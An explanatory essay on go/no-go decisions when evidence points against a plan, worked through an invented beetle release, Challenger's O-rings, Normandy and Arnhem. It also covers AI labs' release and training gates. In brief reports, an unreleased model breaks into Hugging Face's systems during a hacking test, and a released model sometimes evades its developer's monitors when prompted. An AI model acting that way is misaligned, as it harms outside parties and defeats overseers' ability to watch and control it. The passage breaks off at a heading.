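# Launch and go/no-go decisions under contrary evidence

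## What a go/no-go decision under contrary evidence is

A go/no-go decision is a choice, at a set moment, whether to take a step that is hard or impossible to undo. The phrase is most familiar from spaceflight, where a launch manager asks each team in turn whether it is ready, and each answers "go" or "no-go". Military commanders face the same kind of choice before a parachute drop, as do AI companies before releasing a new model.

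Most go/no-go decisions are easy. NASA engineers normally settle the technical problems before the flight readiness review, a meeting about two weeks before launch, and the review usually ends in a unanimous "go", as Kohut and Cohen explain in *Getting to “Yes”* (2013). The difficult decisions are those where some of the evidence points to stopping, but the plan and schedule call for going ahead and most of the people in the room favor it.

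A launch often has several scheduled decision points, each leaving less time than the last to investigate anything new. For launches that NASA buys from commercial companies, its *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005) requires one review 30 to 60 days ahead, another 3 to 12 days ahead, a third no later than the day before, and a poll about five minutes before launch. Everyone in that poll must answer "go". Once the terminal countdown has started, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint.

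Suppose an agriculture ministry plans to release 50,000 foreign beetles to eat a weed that is overrunning the country's pastures. Breeding them took four years. The minister has announced the date, and if the ministry misses the spring, it must wait a year. In tests, the beetles ignored all forty native plants and crops that scientists offered them. Three days before the release, a technician reports that beetles in one cage have laid eggs on bean plants. The programme's director must make the go/no-go decision.

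### Reversibility

Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a step after taking it. People can easily confuse being able to withdraw what they released with being able to repair the harm it did in the meantime.

Some go decisions cannot be undone. Once released beetles breed in the wild, nobody will collect them again. Much the same is true of a rocket that has left the pad or a paratrooper who has left the aircraft. An AI company also cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, run the model on their own machines and train its safeguards away.

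A company can switch off a model that it serves online, because the weights stay on computers it controls and users only send requests. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, says that access to two Anthropic models stopped in this way on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. But a shutdown does not undo earlier harm, such as the theft of a hospital's records by a criminal who used the model.

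People disagree about how reassuring it is that an online model can be switched off. A commentary on OpenAI's safety policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats the misuse of online models as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably occur and be noticed before large-scale misuse occurs. That argument depends on harm starting small. The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only dangers whose severe harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. If such harm came without smaller incidents first, switching the model off would be too late to prevent it.

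There are options between go and no-go. The ministry could try the beetles on an island first, and an AI developer can release a model gradually or to a restricted group. Waiting is usually easier to reverse than going, but if the ministry waits, it loses a season and the weed spreads for another year.

### Contrary evidence and late reports

Contrary evidence is a report, test result or expert judgement that counts against a plan the decision-makers already favour. It only has to be more likely to appear if the plan is unsafe than if it is safe. Eggs laid on bean plants by a caged insect meet that test, but they may still be weak evidence, because an insect with nowhere else to go may lay its eggs on almost anything.

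A late report is contrary evidence that arrives after a plan is set and shortly before it is carried out. Reports of German tanks near Arnhem before Operation Market Garden, the Allied airborne assault on the Netherlands in September 1944, are a famous example. Lateness leaves little time to check a report, though it has no bearing on whether the report is true. It also makes stopping harder, because by then the people and equipment are in place and the date is public.

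Some late reports contain no sign of danger but remove a reason for believing in safety. Kohut and Cohen describe a 2009 shuttle review during which an engineer learned by telephone that a reassuring series of impact tests had used particles of the wrong hardness. The people in the room then had less reason to think the shuttle was safe, although the shuttle itself was no more dangerous than before. In the ministry's case, the equivalent would be a message that half of the forty plants in the original trial were mislabeled.

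### Four outcomes

The director can go or stop, and the step can in truth be safe or unsafe, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The step is unsafe | The step is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | The ministry avoids a disaster | False alarm: the ministry loses a year for nothing |
| **Go** | Disaster: the beetles destroy the bean crop | Success: the beetles eat the weed |

A false alarm is a warning that, if heeded, would have stopped or delayed a safe step. With the same evidence, a decider can usually have fewer disasters only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa.

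To see why, suppose that over many years the ministry considers 100 species of beetle. Ten of them would damage crops and 90 would not, but the ministry does not know which. It counts the eggs that each species lays on crop plants in a cage. The harmful species tend to lay more, but the two groups overlap. The ministry could choose a lax rule or a strict one:

| Rule | Harmful species stopped | Harmful species released | False alarms | Harmless species released |
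|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if there are more than 20 eggs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Stop if there are more than 5 eggs | 9 | 1 | 30 | 60 |

The strict rule prevents four more disasters and causes 25 more false alarms. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change would hold with real ones. Every species that lays more than 20 eggs also lays more than 5, so lowering the threshold can add stops but never remove one. Prevented disasters and false alarms therefore increase together, or at best one of them stays the same.

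Under the strict rule, 30 of the 39 stops are needless, so the ministry's staff will find that the rule is wrong about three times out of four when it halts their work. It may still be an excellent rule, depending on how bad a ruined bean crop is compared with a lost year. That comparison determines the stopping threshold, the probability of disaster above which delay is better than going ahead.

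OpenAI adopted a strict rule of this kind for its own research in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software that monitors models during training and testing and pages staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule will presumably stop some harmless work too, because 30 minutes is little time to investigate an alert.

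The way to ease this trade-off is to get better evidence. If the ministry could watch the beetles in a large enclosure with plenty of weed to choose from, harmless species would stop laying on beans and the two groups would overlap less. A delay is most useful when it allows time for a test like this, because without new evidence the ministry would face the same decision later.

People also learn less from a decision to stop than from a decision to go ahead. If the ministry goes ahead, it finds out whether the beetles were safe, but if it stops, it may never know whether it avoided a disaster or wasted a year.

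### Three ways for a warning to fail

After a disaster, people commonly conclude that somebody ignored the warnings. That can describe three quite different failures.

- **The warning never existed.** Nobody put bean plants in the cages, so there were no eggs to report.
- **The warning existed but did not reach the decider.** The technician wrote the eggs down in the cage log, the supervisor was on leave, and the director signed the release without knowing.
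- **The warning reached the decider, who discounted it.** The director read the note, reasoned that caged beetles lay anywhere, and went ahead.

The remedy depends on which of these occurred. More testing would help a ministry that never tried beans, but not a director who already had the result and set it aside. A better reporting line would help neither. Discounting a warning can be reasonable, since many warnings are weak, and the director may have been right about caged beetles. It becomes a failure when the reasons for it are poor, and a bad outcome alone doesn't show that they were.

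A warning can fail in more than one way, since a middle manager may discount it and also keep it from his superiors. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, before the shuttle was lost in January 1986, lower-level managers knew of the engineers' objections but the officials who approved the launch did not.

The hardest warnings to notice are those that were never produced, because the record looks the same whether a danger is absent or nobody tested for it. OpenAI acknowledged that, until the summer of 2026, its monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. A run outside that coverage could go badly wrong without triggering an alert.

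### How an AI model comes to a release decision

A large AI model starts as a network of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. Training software adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. In a later stage called reinforcement learning (RL), the model takes actions, such as writing and running code, and the software rewards it for good results.

Staff then test the model, often while training continues. Ability tests measure the most dangerous things it could do, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers on its own. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions or cheats and deceives. A very capable model may behave very well, and a badly behaved one may be too weak to do much damage.

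The company's next step depends on the capability thresholds named in its safety policy. These are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, monitoring users and the model, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights from theft.

Sign-off under OpenAI's 2025 framework starts with automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a threshold may be near. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If it has, a second report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee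 of the board oversees it. OpenAI treats any single round of ability tests as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

These procedures change quickly. OpenAI was already rewriting its 2025 framework in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft a risk report and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide on development and release, and ordinarily inform the board afterwards. At both companies, the people who find a problem advise the executives, who make the decision.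 In NASA's final poll, by contrast, a single team can delay the launch by withholding its "go".

The public sees the result mainly in the system card, where a developer reports the tests and safety judgements behind a model's release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which overlap with its system cards but appear every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. System cards often contain evidence both for and against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), a summary of the card for its model GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra stayed within its permissions better than its predecessor but could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try.

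A developer can revisit the decision after release. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a developer that finds the remaining risk too high can add safeguards and assess the model again, halt deployment, or recall a model already in use. They also point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to start using a new model internally, which often happens before public release.

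### Why training can be a go/no-go matter

The ministry's beetles could do their damage without being released, by escaping from the greenhouse while the staff were still breeding them. AI models now pose a similar problem. A model in training or testing may run code and use tools, and if it is poorly isolated, it can reach other people's computers. In 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

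OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own, and notes that the second kind can occur during internal development as well as after release. A thief can also steal the weights of a model the company never meant to publish. A company that makes its only safety decision at release may therefore make it too late.

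Some policies put a gate earlier, during development. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest threshold, "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing both development and deployment if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

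A training run differs from a rocket launch in that staff can interrupt it and start again, as OpenAI did that summer. But a run also has no countdown, so it goes on unless the company picks a point at which somebody must look at the evidence and decide whether to continue.

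## How likely disaster must be to justify waiting

The director of the beetle programme will never be certain that the beetles are safe. To decide whether to wait, the director has to compare the downsides of a delay with the danger it removes.

Let p1 be the chance of disaster if the ministry goes ahead now, and p0 the chance if it waits. A disaster brings a loss L. Waiting costs C, whether or not the beetles are dangerous. The expected loss, meaning the average over many decisions of this kind, is p1 × L for going now and p0 × L + C for waiting. Waiting is therefore better when

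(p1 − p0) × L > C

Dividing by L and moving p0 across gives p1 > p0 + C/L. The right-hand side is the stopping threshold.

Suppose a ruined bean crop would leave the country $500 million worse off than never releasing the beetles, and a lost spring would cost $20 million. If it waited, the ministry would spend the year on a trial in a large enclosure, which would expose nine out of ten harmful species, and would abandon any species that failed. Waiting then removes nine tenths of the risk, so it is worthwhile if 0.9 × p1 × $500 million is more than $20 million, or p1 is above about 4.4%.

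So the director can think the beetles are very probably safe and still be right to wait. But a large p1 isn't enough on its own to justify waiting. If the ministry would learn nothing and change nothing during the year, p0 equals p1, and a large danger would be a reason to cancel the release but not to postpone it.

The threshold falls as the possible loss rises. If a ruined crop would cost $5 billion, the threshold would be about 0.44%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For AI that might threaten the human species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A company that would pay the whole cost of a delay but bear only part of the loss from a disaster will tend to set its threshold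 too high.

One objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry when the probabilities are tiny, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only for AI. A better answer is that L is multiplied by p1 − p0, so anyone who warns of a disaster must also explain why a delay would make it less likely. For most far-fetched catastrophes, a delay would barely change the probability.

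### What a warning does to the estimate

Before the technician's report, the director thought there was a 2% chance that the beetles would attack crops. That is below the 4.4% threshold for waiting, so the ministry was right to plan a release. The director now has to decide how much the eggs on bean plants should change that estimate.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 species with records as good as this one's are harmful, and that half of the harmful species and a tenth of the harmless ones would lay eggs on beans in a cage. Then 10 harmful species and 98 of the 980 harmless ones would lay on the beans, so a species that did would have a 10 in 108 chance of being harmful, or about 9%.

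This is Bayes' rule, which is quicker to apply using odds. The starting odds of danger are 2 to 98. The warning is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so multiplying by five gives odds of 10 to 98, which is again about 9%.

| Chance of disaster before the warning | Warning 2 times likelier if danger is real | 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
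| 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

At a 9% chance of disaster, waiting is clearly better because it costs $20 million and removes about $42 million of expected loss, even though the odds are about ten to one that the warning is a false alarm. A much weaker warning would also have justified waiting. Starting from 2%, any report more than about 2.3 times as likely under danger as under safety raises the estimate above the threshold.

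In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recommends this kind of reasoning for interpreting early signs of accidents because it works without a large statistical database. The analyst needs a starting probability and the signal's false positive and false negative rates. The analyst can also combine several signals, but must account for how they depend on each other. A second, separate trial that gave an equally strong warning about the beetles would raise the estimate from 9% to 34%. If the technician's supervisor looked into the same cage and saw the same eggs, the estimate should hardly rise.

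### The O-rings at 31°F

The best-known attempt to put numbers on a real late report concerns the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments connected by six "field joints" in total, each sealed by a primary and a backup rubber O-ring. The night before the launch of January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. The forecast was 31°F, while the joints had been at 53°F in the coldest earlier launch.

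Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) asked what anyone could have predicted from data available before the *Challenger* launch. Their introduction, reprinted in a University of Waterloo teaching sheet (Cherry, *Challenger*), describes the chart that participants discussed the night before the launch. It had a point for each flight with heat damage to its field-joint O-rings. Damage appeared at both ends of the temperature range, so the participants saw no evidence that temperature mattered.

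All four launches below 65°F had damaged field-joint O-rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches. The chart didn't show this difference because it left out every flight without damage, which people thought contributed no information.

Using data from the 23 earlier flights with usable records, the three statisticians estimated that the chance of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

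The same kind of calculation appears in full in the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It is not an independent check. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), to which it is an appendix, lists Hoadley among the committee's members. The committee also offered the calculation only as an illustration of method. But it is the easiest way to see where such a figure comes from. For hot gas to escape through a joint, several things had to go wrong in turn:

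| Step | Estimated chance at 31°F | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary O-ring | 95% | A curve fitted to the earlier flights |
| Gas also blows past the eroded primary | 29% | 7 cases out of 24 |
| Gas then erodes the backup O-ring | 29% | 2 cases out of 7 |
| The eroded backup fails | Unknown | No backup had failed before |

The curve in the top row comes from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some measured quantity. If p is the chance of erosion in one joint and t is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted curve is

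ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

The committee chose the coefficients that made the actual pattern of damage most probable. At 31°F the right-hand side is about 3, which gives p = 95%. At 60°F it is −1.9, which gives p = 13%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three known steps gives about 8% for each joint. If an eroded backup fails one time in four, the chance of losing a given joint is about 2%, and the chance of losing at least one of six is about 11%. Repeating the calculation with the 60°F figure for erosion gives 1.6%. These results are close to the published 13% and 2%.

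The published figures imply that waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk of disaster by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore the better choice unless the delay did more than about a ninth as much harm as losing an orbiter and seven lives, and a few days on the launch pad would have done far less harm than that.

The risk estimate for 31°F is weak because the earlier launches were all between 53°F and 81°F. A curve that fits well in that range may be badly wrong 22 degrees below it, because rubber could stiffen suddenly at some temperature or the effect of cold could level off. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation" and consider logistic regression inherently deficient for it. They propose a model that uses engineers' judgement where flight data are lacking.

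The National Research Council's 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F was wide, from 50% to 100%. If the backup failed one time in four, the interval for the probability of losing a joint on the mission ran from 1% to about 12%. Even that range holds only if the curve keeps its shape in the cold.

None of this justifies the decision to launch. Even if waiting for warmer weather had reduced the risk of disaster by only half a percentage point, it would have been worthwhile unless the delay was more than one two-hundredth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The risk at 31°F was also more uncertain than the risk at 60°F, because only the warmer temperature was within NASA's experience.

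### Whether anyone could have drawn the chart that night

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had the right theory and the evidence to support it, but scattered that evidence across 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature. He believed that a single graph that included the undamaged flights would have stopped the launch.

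Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against launching, and others who defend the engineers reply that they could not have plotted O-ring damage against temperature. They knew the O-ring temperature for only two damaged flights, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. The previous September, Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures, but he never received them. Air temperatures would not have been a good substitute, because the flight with 53°F joints had taken off in 64°F air after standing for days in the cold.

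They also say that Tufte plotted the wrong measure. His damage index combined erosion, heating and blow-by (hot gas escaping past a ring that has not sealed), but the engineers were mainly afraid of blow-by. It had occurred on both the 53°F and 75°F flights, but the soot was black and extensive at 53°F and light grey and much less extensive at 75°F. In a bench test, an O-ring had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. However, four ground firings with joints at 47°F to 50°F had gone without trouble.

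The defenders seem right about what the engineers had in the room. Tufte is right that the full record would have been far more persuasive, and that record existed, since investigators and statisticians used it afterwards. NASA and Thiokol could therefore have had the 13% figure with some days of work, but nobody at the meeting had it. A delay would have given them warmer joints and time to find the missing temperatures.

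### The value of waiting for the next report

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody could restore it later and better information about its value was on the way. Because someone who preserves the land now can still develop it next year, they showed that the decider should reduce the expected benefits of developing it now, even if the decider does not particularly dislike risk. Economists call the size of this reduction option value, or quasi-option value.

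In the beetle case, suppose that successful weed control is worth $100 million and a disaster would cost $500 million. With a 9% chance of disaster, releasing the beetles now is worth about $44 million on average, so a director choosing only between releasing and cancelling would release them. But waiting for the enclosure trial is worth about $66 million, even after subtracting the cost of the lost year, because the ministry would usually find out in time if the beetles were harmful.

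The trial is worth nothing if the director would release the beetles whatever happened in the enclosure. It would be worth much less if the ministry could collect the beetles again at the first sign of trouble, because the ministry could then learn from the release itself.

General Dwight Eisenhower's decisions before the Normandy landings in June 1944 show how quickly the harm from waiting can change. The landings needed a low tide soon after dawn, and the airborne troops needed moonlight. June 5, 6 and 7 were suitable, and Eisenhower had chosen June 5. Early on June 4 his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, forecast strong winds and low cloud in the Channel for the next day. Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the ground forces, was ready to go anyway. Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day, and ships already at sea turned back.

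Launching the invasion on June 5 would have been irreversible, and the weather that day threatened both the landing craft and the air support. Waiting delayed the invasion by a day but left June 6 available, and Stagg would have a new forecast within hours. On the evening of June 4, he forecast a short break in the storm. Eisenhower chose June 6 and confirmed the order early on June 5.

The weather for June 6 was still poor enough that a commander who looked only at p1 might have waited again, but C had risen sharply. Ships that had been at sea would have to refuel, which made June 7 impractical, and the next suitable tides were around June 19, without the moonlight. Tens of thousands of soldiers already knew where they were going, and a delay would have given the Germans two more weeks to find out. So p0 might have been higher than p1, in which case waiting would have been wrong even if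 C had been zero.

A severe gale struck the Channel on June 19 and lasted until June 22, wrecking the American artificial harbour off Omaha Beach. An invasion planned for the tides on those dates would have met the storm or been postponed again. Nobody could have forecast the gale on June 4, so it does not prove that Eisenhower was right to go, though people often cite it as proof. His decision was good because the known harm from another delay was great and the benefit was doubtful.

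### When the official risk is very small

So far p1 has been a number that people more or less believe. Often, though, the decider receives a reassuring figure with many zeros in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such figures are hard to take at face value. An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving its chance if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the decider needs is

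P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

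The chance that the experts are wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case, or in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

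A risk estimate can depend heavily on what the analyst counts as a warning sign. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a student estimated that the shuttle's heat-shield tiles created about a one in 1,000 chance of losing the vehicle on each flight. They counted weakly bonded tiles. A NASA contractor later counted tiles lost in flight instead, and because only one tile had been lost in 68 flights, the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After the shuttle lost two more tiles, the estimate rose back to about one in 1,000.

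If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other value is higher. For a figure like 10%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower, and the correction is small anyway. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. In spoken remarks, a physicist put the chance at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which would require more confidence than anyone can have in an argument.

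Ord and colleagues suggest guarding against a flawed argument by adding a second one that does not depend on the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two analyses by the same people, or from the same data, give much less protection.

In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on Challenger, Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate below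 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

The managers replied that a crewed vehicle was different, because its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Suppose an official thought there was a 90% chance that the managers' argument was sound, and that the engineers' 1 in 100 applied if it was not. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the managers' figure. For the risk to be as low as 2 in 100,000, the official would have to be 99.9% sure that the managers were right. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

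### Deciding with only a range

Some people argue that the threshold is useless for a new kind of system because, unlike rockets, it has no long record of failures, so any probability of disaster is invented. Price replies that this is a difference of degree. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers constantly have to use rough, contested estimates from experts. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

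Describing a probability in words instead of numbers still involves a guess, but makes the guess harder to see. When a National Research Council committee examined NASA's proposed scheme for ranking shuttle hazards, it found that "very unlikely" appeared to mean about one in a million in one column and, in some cases, one in a hundred in the next. Two engineers with the same beliefs could therefore have ranked the same hazards differently.

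The objection has some force. A single figure such as 9.3% suggests a precision that nobody has, and it is more honest to give a range. But a range is often enough for a decision, because the director can work out the threshold from the costs and from what the delay would achieve, before anyone estimates the danger. The ministry should wait if the experts' whole range is above the 4.4% threshold and go if it is all below, and in either case the experts need not settle their differences.

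The decision is harder when the estimated chance of disaster is a range that includes the threshold, say from 1% to 15%. If the true figure is 15%, going ahead is worse than waiting by $47.5 million on average. If it is 1%, waiting is worse by $15.5 million. A director who wants to avoid the larger of these two losses will wait. But anybody can make this rule favor waiting by raising the top of the range, so the director should ask what evidence supports 15% and whether a quick test could rule it out.

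Even a very wide range of estimates for the chance of disaster still allows a decision about a short delay. If the harm from waiting a week is one hundred-thousandth of the possible loss, the delay has to lower the chance of disaster by 1 in 100,000 to be justified, and checking a specific late report will often do that. If every week of waiting does the same harm, a year's delay would have to lower the chance by about fifty times as much.

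p0 also has a range, which people tend to forget. An AI company that delays a risky model by six months may use the time to improve its safeguards, or a competitor may release something equally dangerous in the meantime. In the second case, the delay has removed little of the risk to the public, even if the company's own model is now much safer. People who argue for a delay should be able to say how they would use it.

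## Telling a warning from noise before the event

The director of the beetle programme could weigh the technician's report because she knew roughly how often harmful and harmless species lay eggs on beans. Most people who receive a warning have no such figures. They have many reports, some of which conflict, and must decide which ones bear on the danger. Operation Market Garden is an example of how hard this is, and enough of its intelligence papers survive to follow the warnings from day to day.

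### Operation Market Garden

By early September 1944 the German army in the west was retreating rapidly from Normandy. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the Allied 21st Army Group, wanted to advance through the Netherlands into Germany before the end of the year. Under his first plan, Comet, a single British airborne division would seize bridges over the Maas, the Waal and the lower Rhine, the last of them at Arnhem. The British Second Army, under Miles Dempsey, would then cross the bridges and surround the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Comet was approved on September 4. Sebastian Ritchie's *Arnhem* (2024), a study for the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch, describes what the Allies learned next.

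On September 5, British codebreakers read a German order sending the parts of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions that were not in action to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A message decrypted the next day placed the headquarters of their corps, II SS Panzer Corps, and the 9th Division at Arnhem itself. Montgomery's intelligence staff, under Brigadier Edgar Williams, seem to have been sceptical. The German retreat was so chaotic that an order did not prove anyone had carried it out, and both divisions had lost most of their strength in Normandy.

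The news still reached the 1st Airborne Division. On September 7, Frederick Browning, who commanded the British airborne corps, told its senior officers that the panzer corps might be refitting near Arnhem. The division's own intelligence summary that day mentioned a "broken" panzer division with about 50 tanks. By September 8, the summary listed both panzer divisions as a possible threat, and a Dutch resistance group had reported German troops moving into barracks and schools in Arnhem.

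Dempsey wrote in his diary that the enemy seemed likely to do all he could to hold Arnhem and Nijmegen, so he proposed crossing the Rhine at Wesel instead. Montgomery insisted on Arnhem. The British Chiefs of Staff supported him because an advance there might cut the supply line of the V-2 rockets that had begun to hit London on September 8. On September 10 Montgomery and Dempsey settled on a larger airborne force of three divisions instead of one. Two American divisions would take the bridges further south so that the British division could concentrate on Arnhem. The airborne landings were named Market and the ground advance Garden.

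So the Allies did not simply ignore the early warnings. They kept the objective and tripled the airborne force.

Between September 11 and 13, the Allies received Dutch reports that parts of the 9th Division had arrived at Arnhem and that "panzer troops" were in a named barracks. Montgomery's staff thought this possible but not certain, and still insisted that the corps was too weak to be a serious threat. On September 12 Anthony Tasker, the head of intelligence for the Allied airborne army, travelled from England to Belgium and found that Dempsey's headquarters now shared this view. Officers there told him that many of the units once suspected around Arnhem had moved up to the front. Tasker found no direct evidence of much in the area besides anti-aircraft guns.

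His visit changed what the paratroopers were told. The summary of September 13 had still warned of some 10,000 troops north of Arnhem, who might be one or two battered panzer divisions re-forming. The next day's summary gave "a more optimistic estimate", based on the general argument that Germany was so short of men that anybody able to fight must already be at the front. By that reasoning, the men in Arnhem's barracks were probably not fighting troops. Also on September 14, a Dutch report to British intelligence gave specific locations for the 9th Division just northeast of the town.

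By now the Dutch reports had alarmed Eisenhower's headquarters. His chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, went to Montgomery in person and proposed landing a second airborne division at Arnhem, if necessary by giving up some of the American landings further south. Montgomery refused and, Bedell Smith later recalled, "ridiculed the idea".

The landings began on September 17. The historian Max Hastings notes in The New York Review of Books that the first British troops took more than six hours to reach the Arnhem bridge. German units cut them off, and the ground column never got to them. British airborne losses were about 1,500 dead and 6,000 captured.

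### The photographs of the tanks

In the better-known story of these warnings, Brian Urquhart, Browning's intelligence officer, obtains air photographs of German tanks near Arnhem a few days before the landings. Browning dismisses them, and soon afterwards the army sends Urquhart on leave, officially for medical reasons. Cornelius Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far* (1974) and the film based on it made the episode famous. Bradley (2001) still presented it as fact in *Market Garden*, a paper for the US Air War College.

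In a 1967 interview, Urquhart said that he had received low-level photographs from an aircraft whose main job was to look for V-2 launchers. But in his memoirs, twenty years later, he wrote that he had ordered the flight himself to convince Browning.

Ritchie shows that neither version fits the archive. For low-level work, the squadron that Urquhart named used forward-facing cameras that covered a small area. They suited a bridge or a radar mast, and the pilot had to know beforehand exactly where to point the aircraft. The squadron's records list low-level flights to photograph the bridges on September 6, but none that matches Urquhart's. In the memoirs, the first reports of the panzer corps also arrive after the approval of Market Garden, but Browning had briefed officers about them when the plan was still Comet. Still, the story had some basis, since a second officer, Tony Hibbert, remembered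 that on about September 12 Urquhart showed him pictures of tanks under trees.

In 2014 a photograph that fits Hibbert's description turned up in the collection of Wageningen University in the Netherlands. A Spitfire pilot had taken it from high altitude on September 12, as one of 942 pictures of the Arnhem and Nijmegen area. It shows tanks and other vehicles along a track in the Deelerwoud, a forest a few miles north of Arnhem. Ritchie thinks Urquhart probably received enlargements of this picture and the adjacent one, and later mistook them for low-level shots.

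The tanks that can be identified are Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns. By then Panzer IIIs had left front-line service, and nearly all front-line Panzer IVs had longer guns. Ritchie concludes that the tanks did not belong to II SS Panzer Corps. They probably belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Göring Division, an armoured formation of the German air force, which had long exercised in the area. On September 11 that regiment was ordered to send everything it had south to Eindhoven. When another aircraft passed over the forest late on September 12, the tanks had gone. On September 17 American paratroopers near Eindhoven met the same mixture of old tanks, which fled when Allied fighter-bombers attacked them.

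No document names the unit in the photograph, so the identification is an inference from the types of tank, the dates and the regimental commander's diary. The inference is good because the Allies met that combination of old tanks nowhere else.

The best-known warning before Arnhem was a photograph of obsolete tanks that drove away within hours and took no part in the battle. An experienced officer who studied it closely could reasonably have decided that it showed a second-line unit. Hastings calls the photographs redundant because the decrypts had already revealed the panzer divisions.

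### What the Allies got wrong

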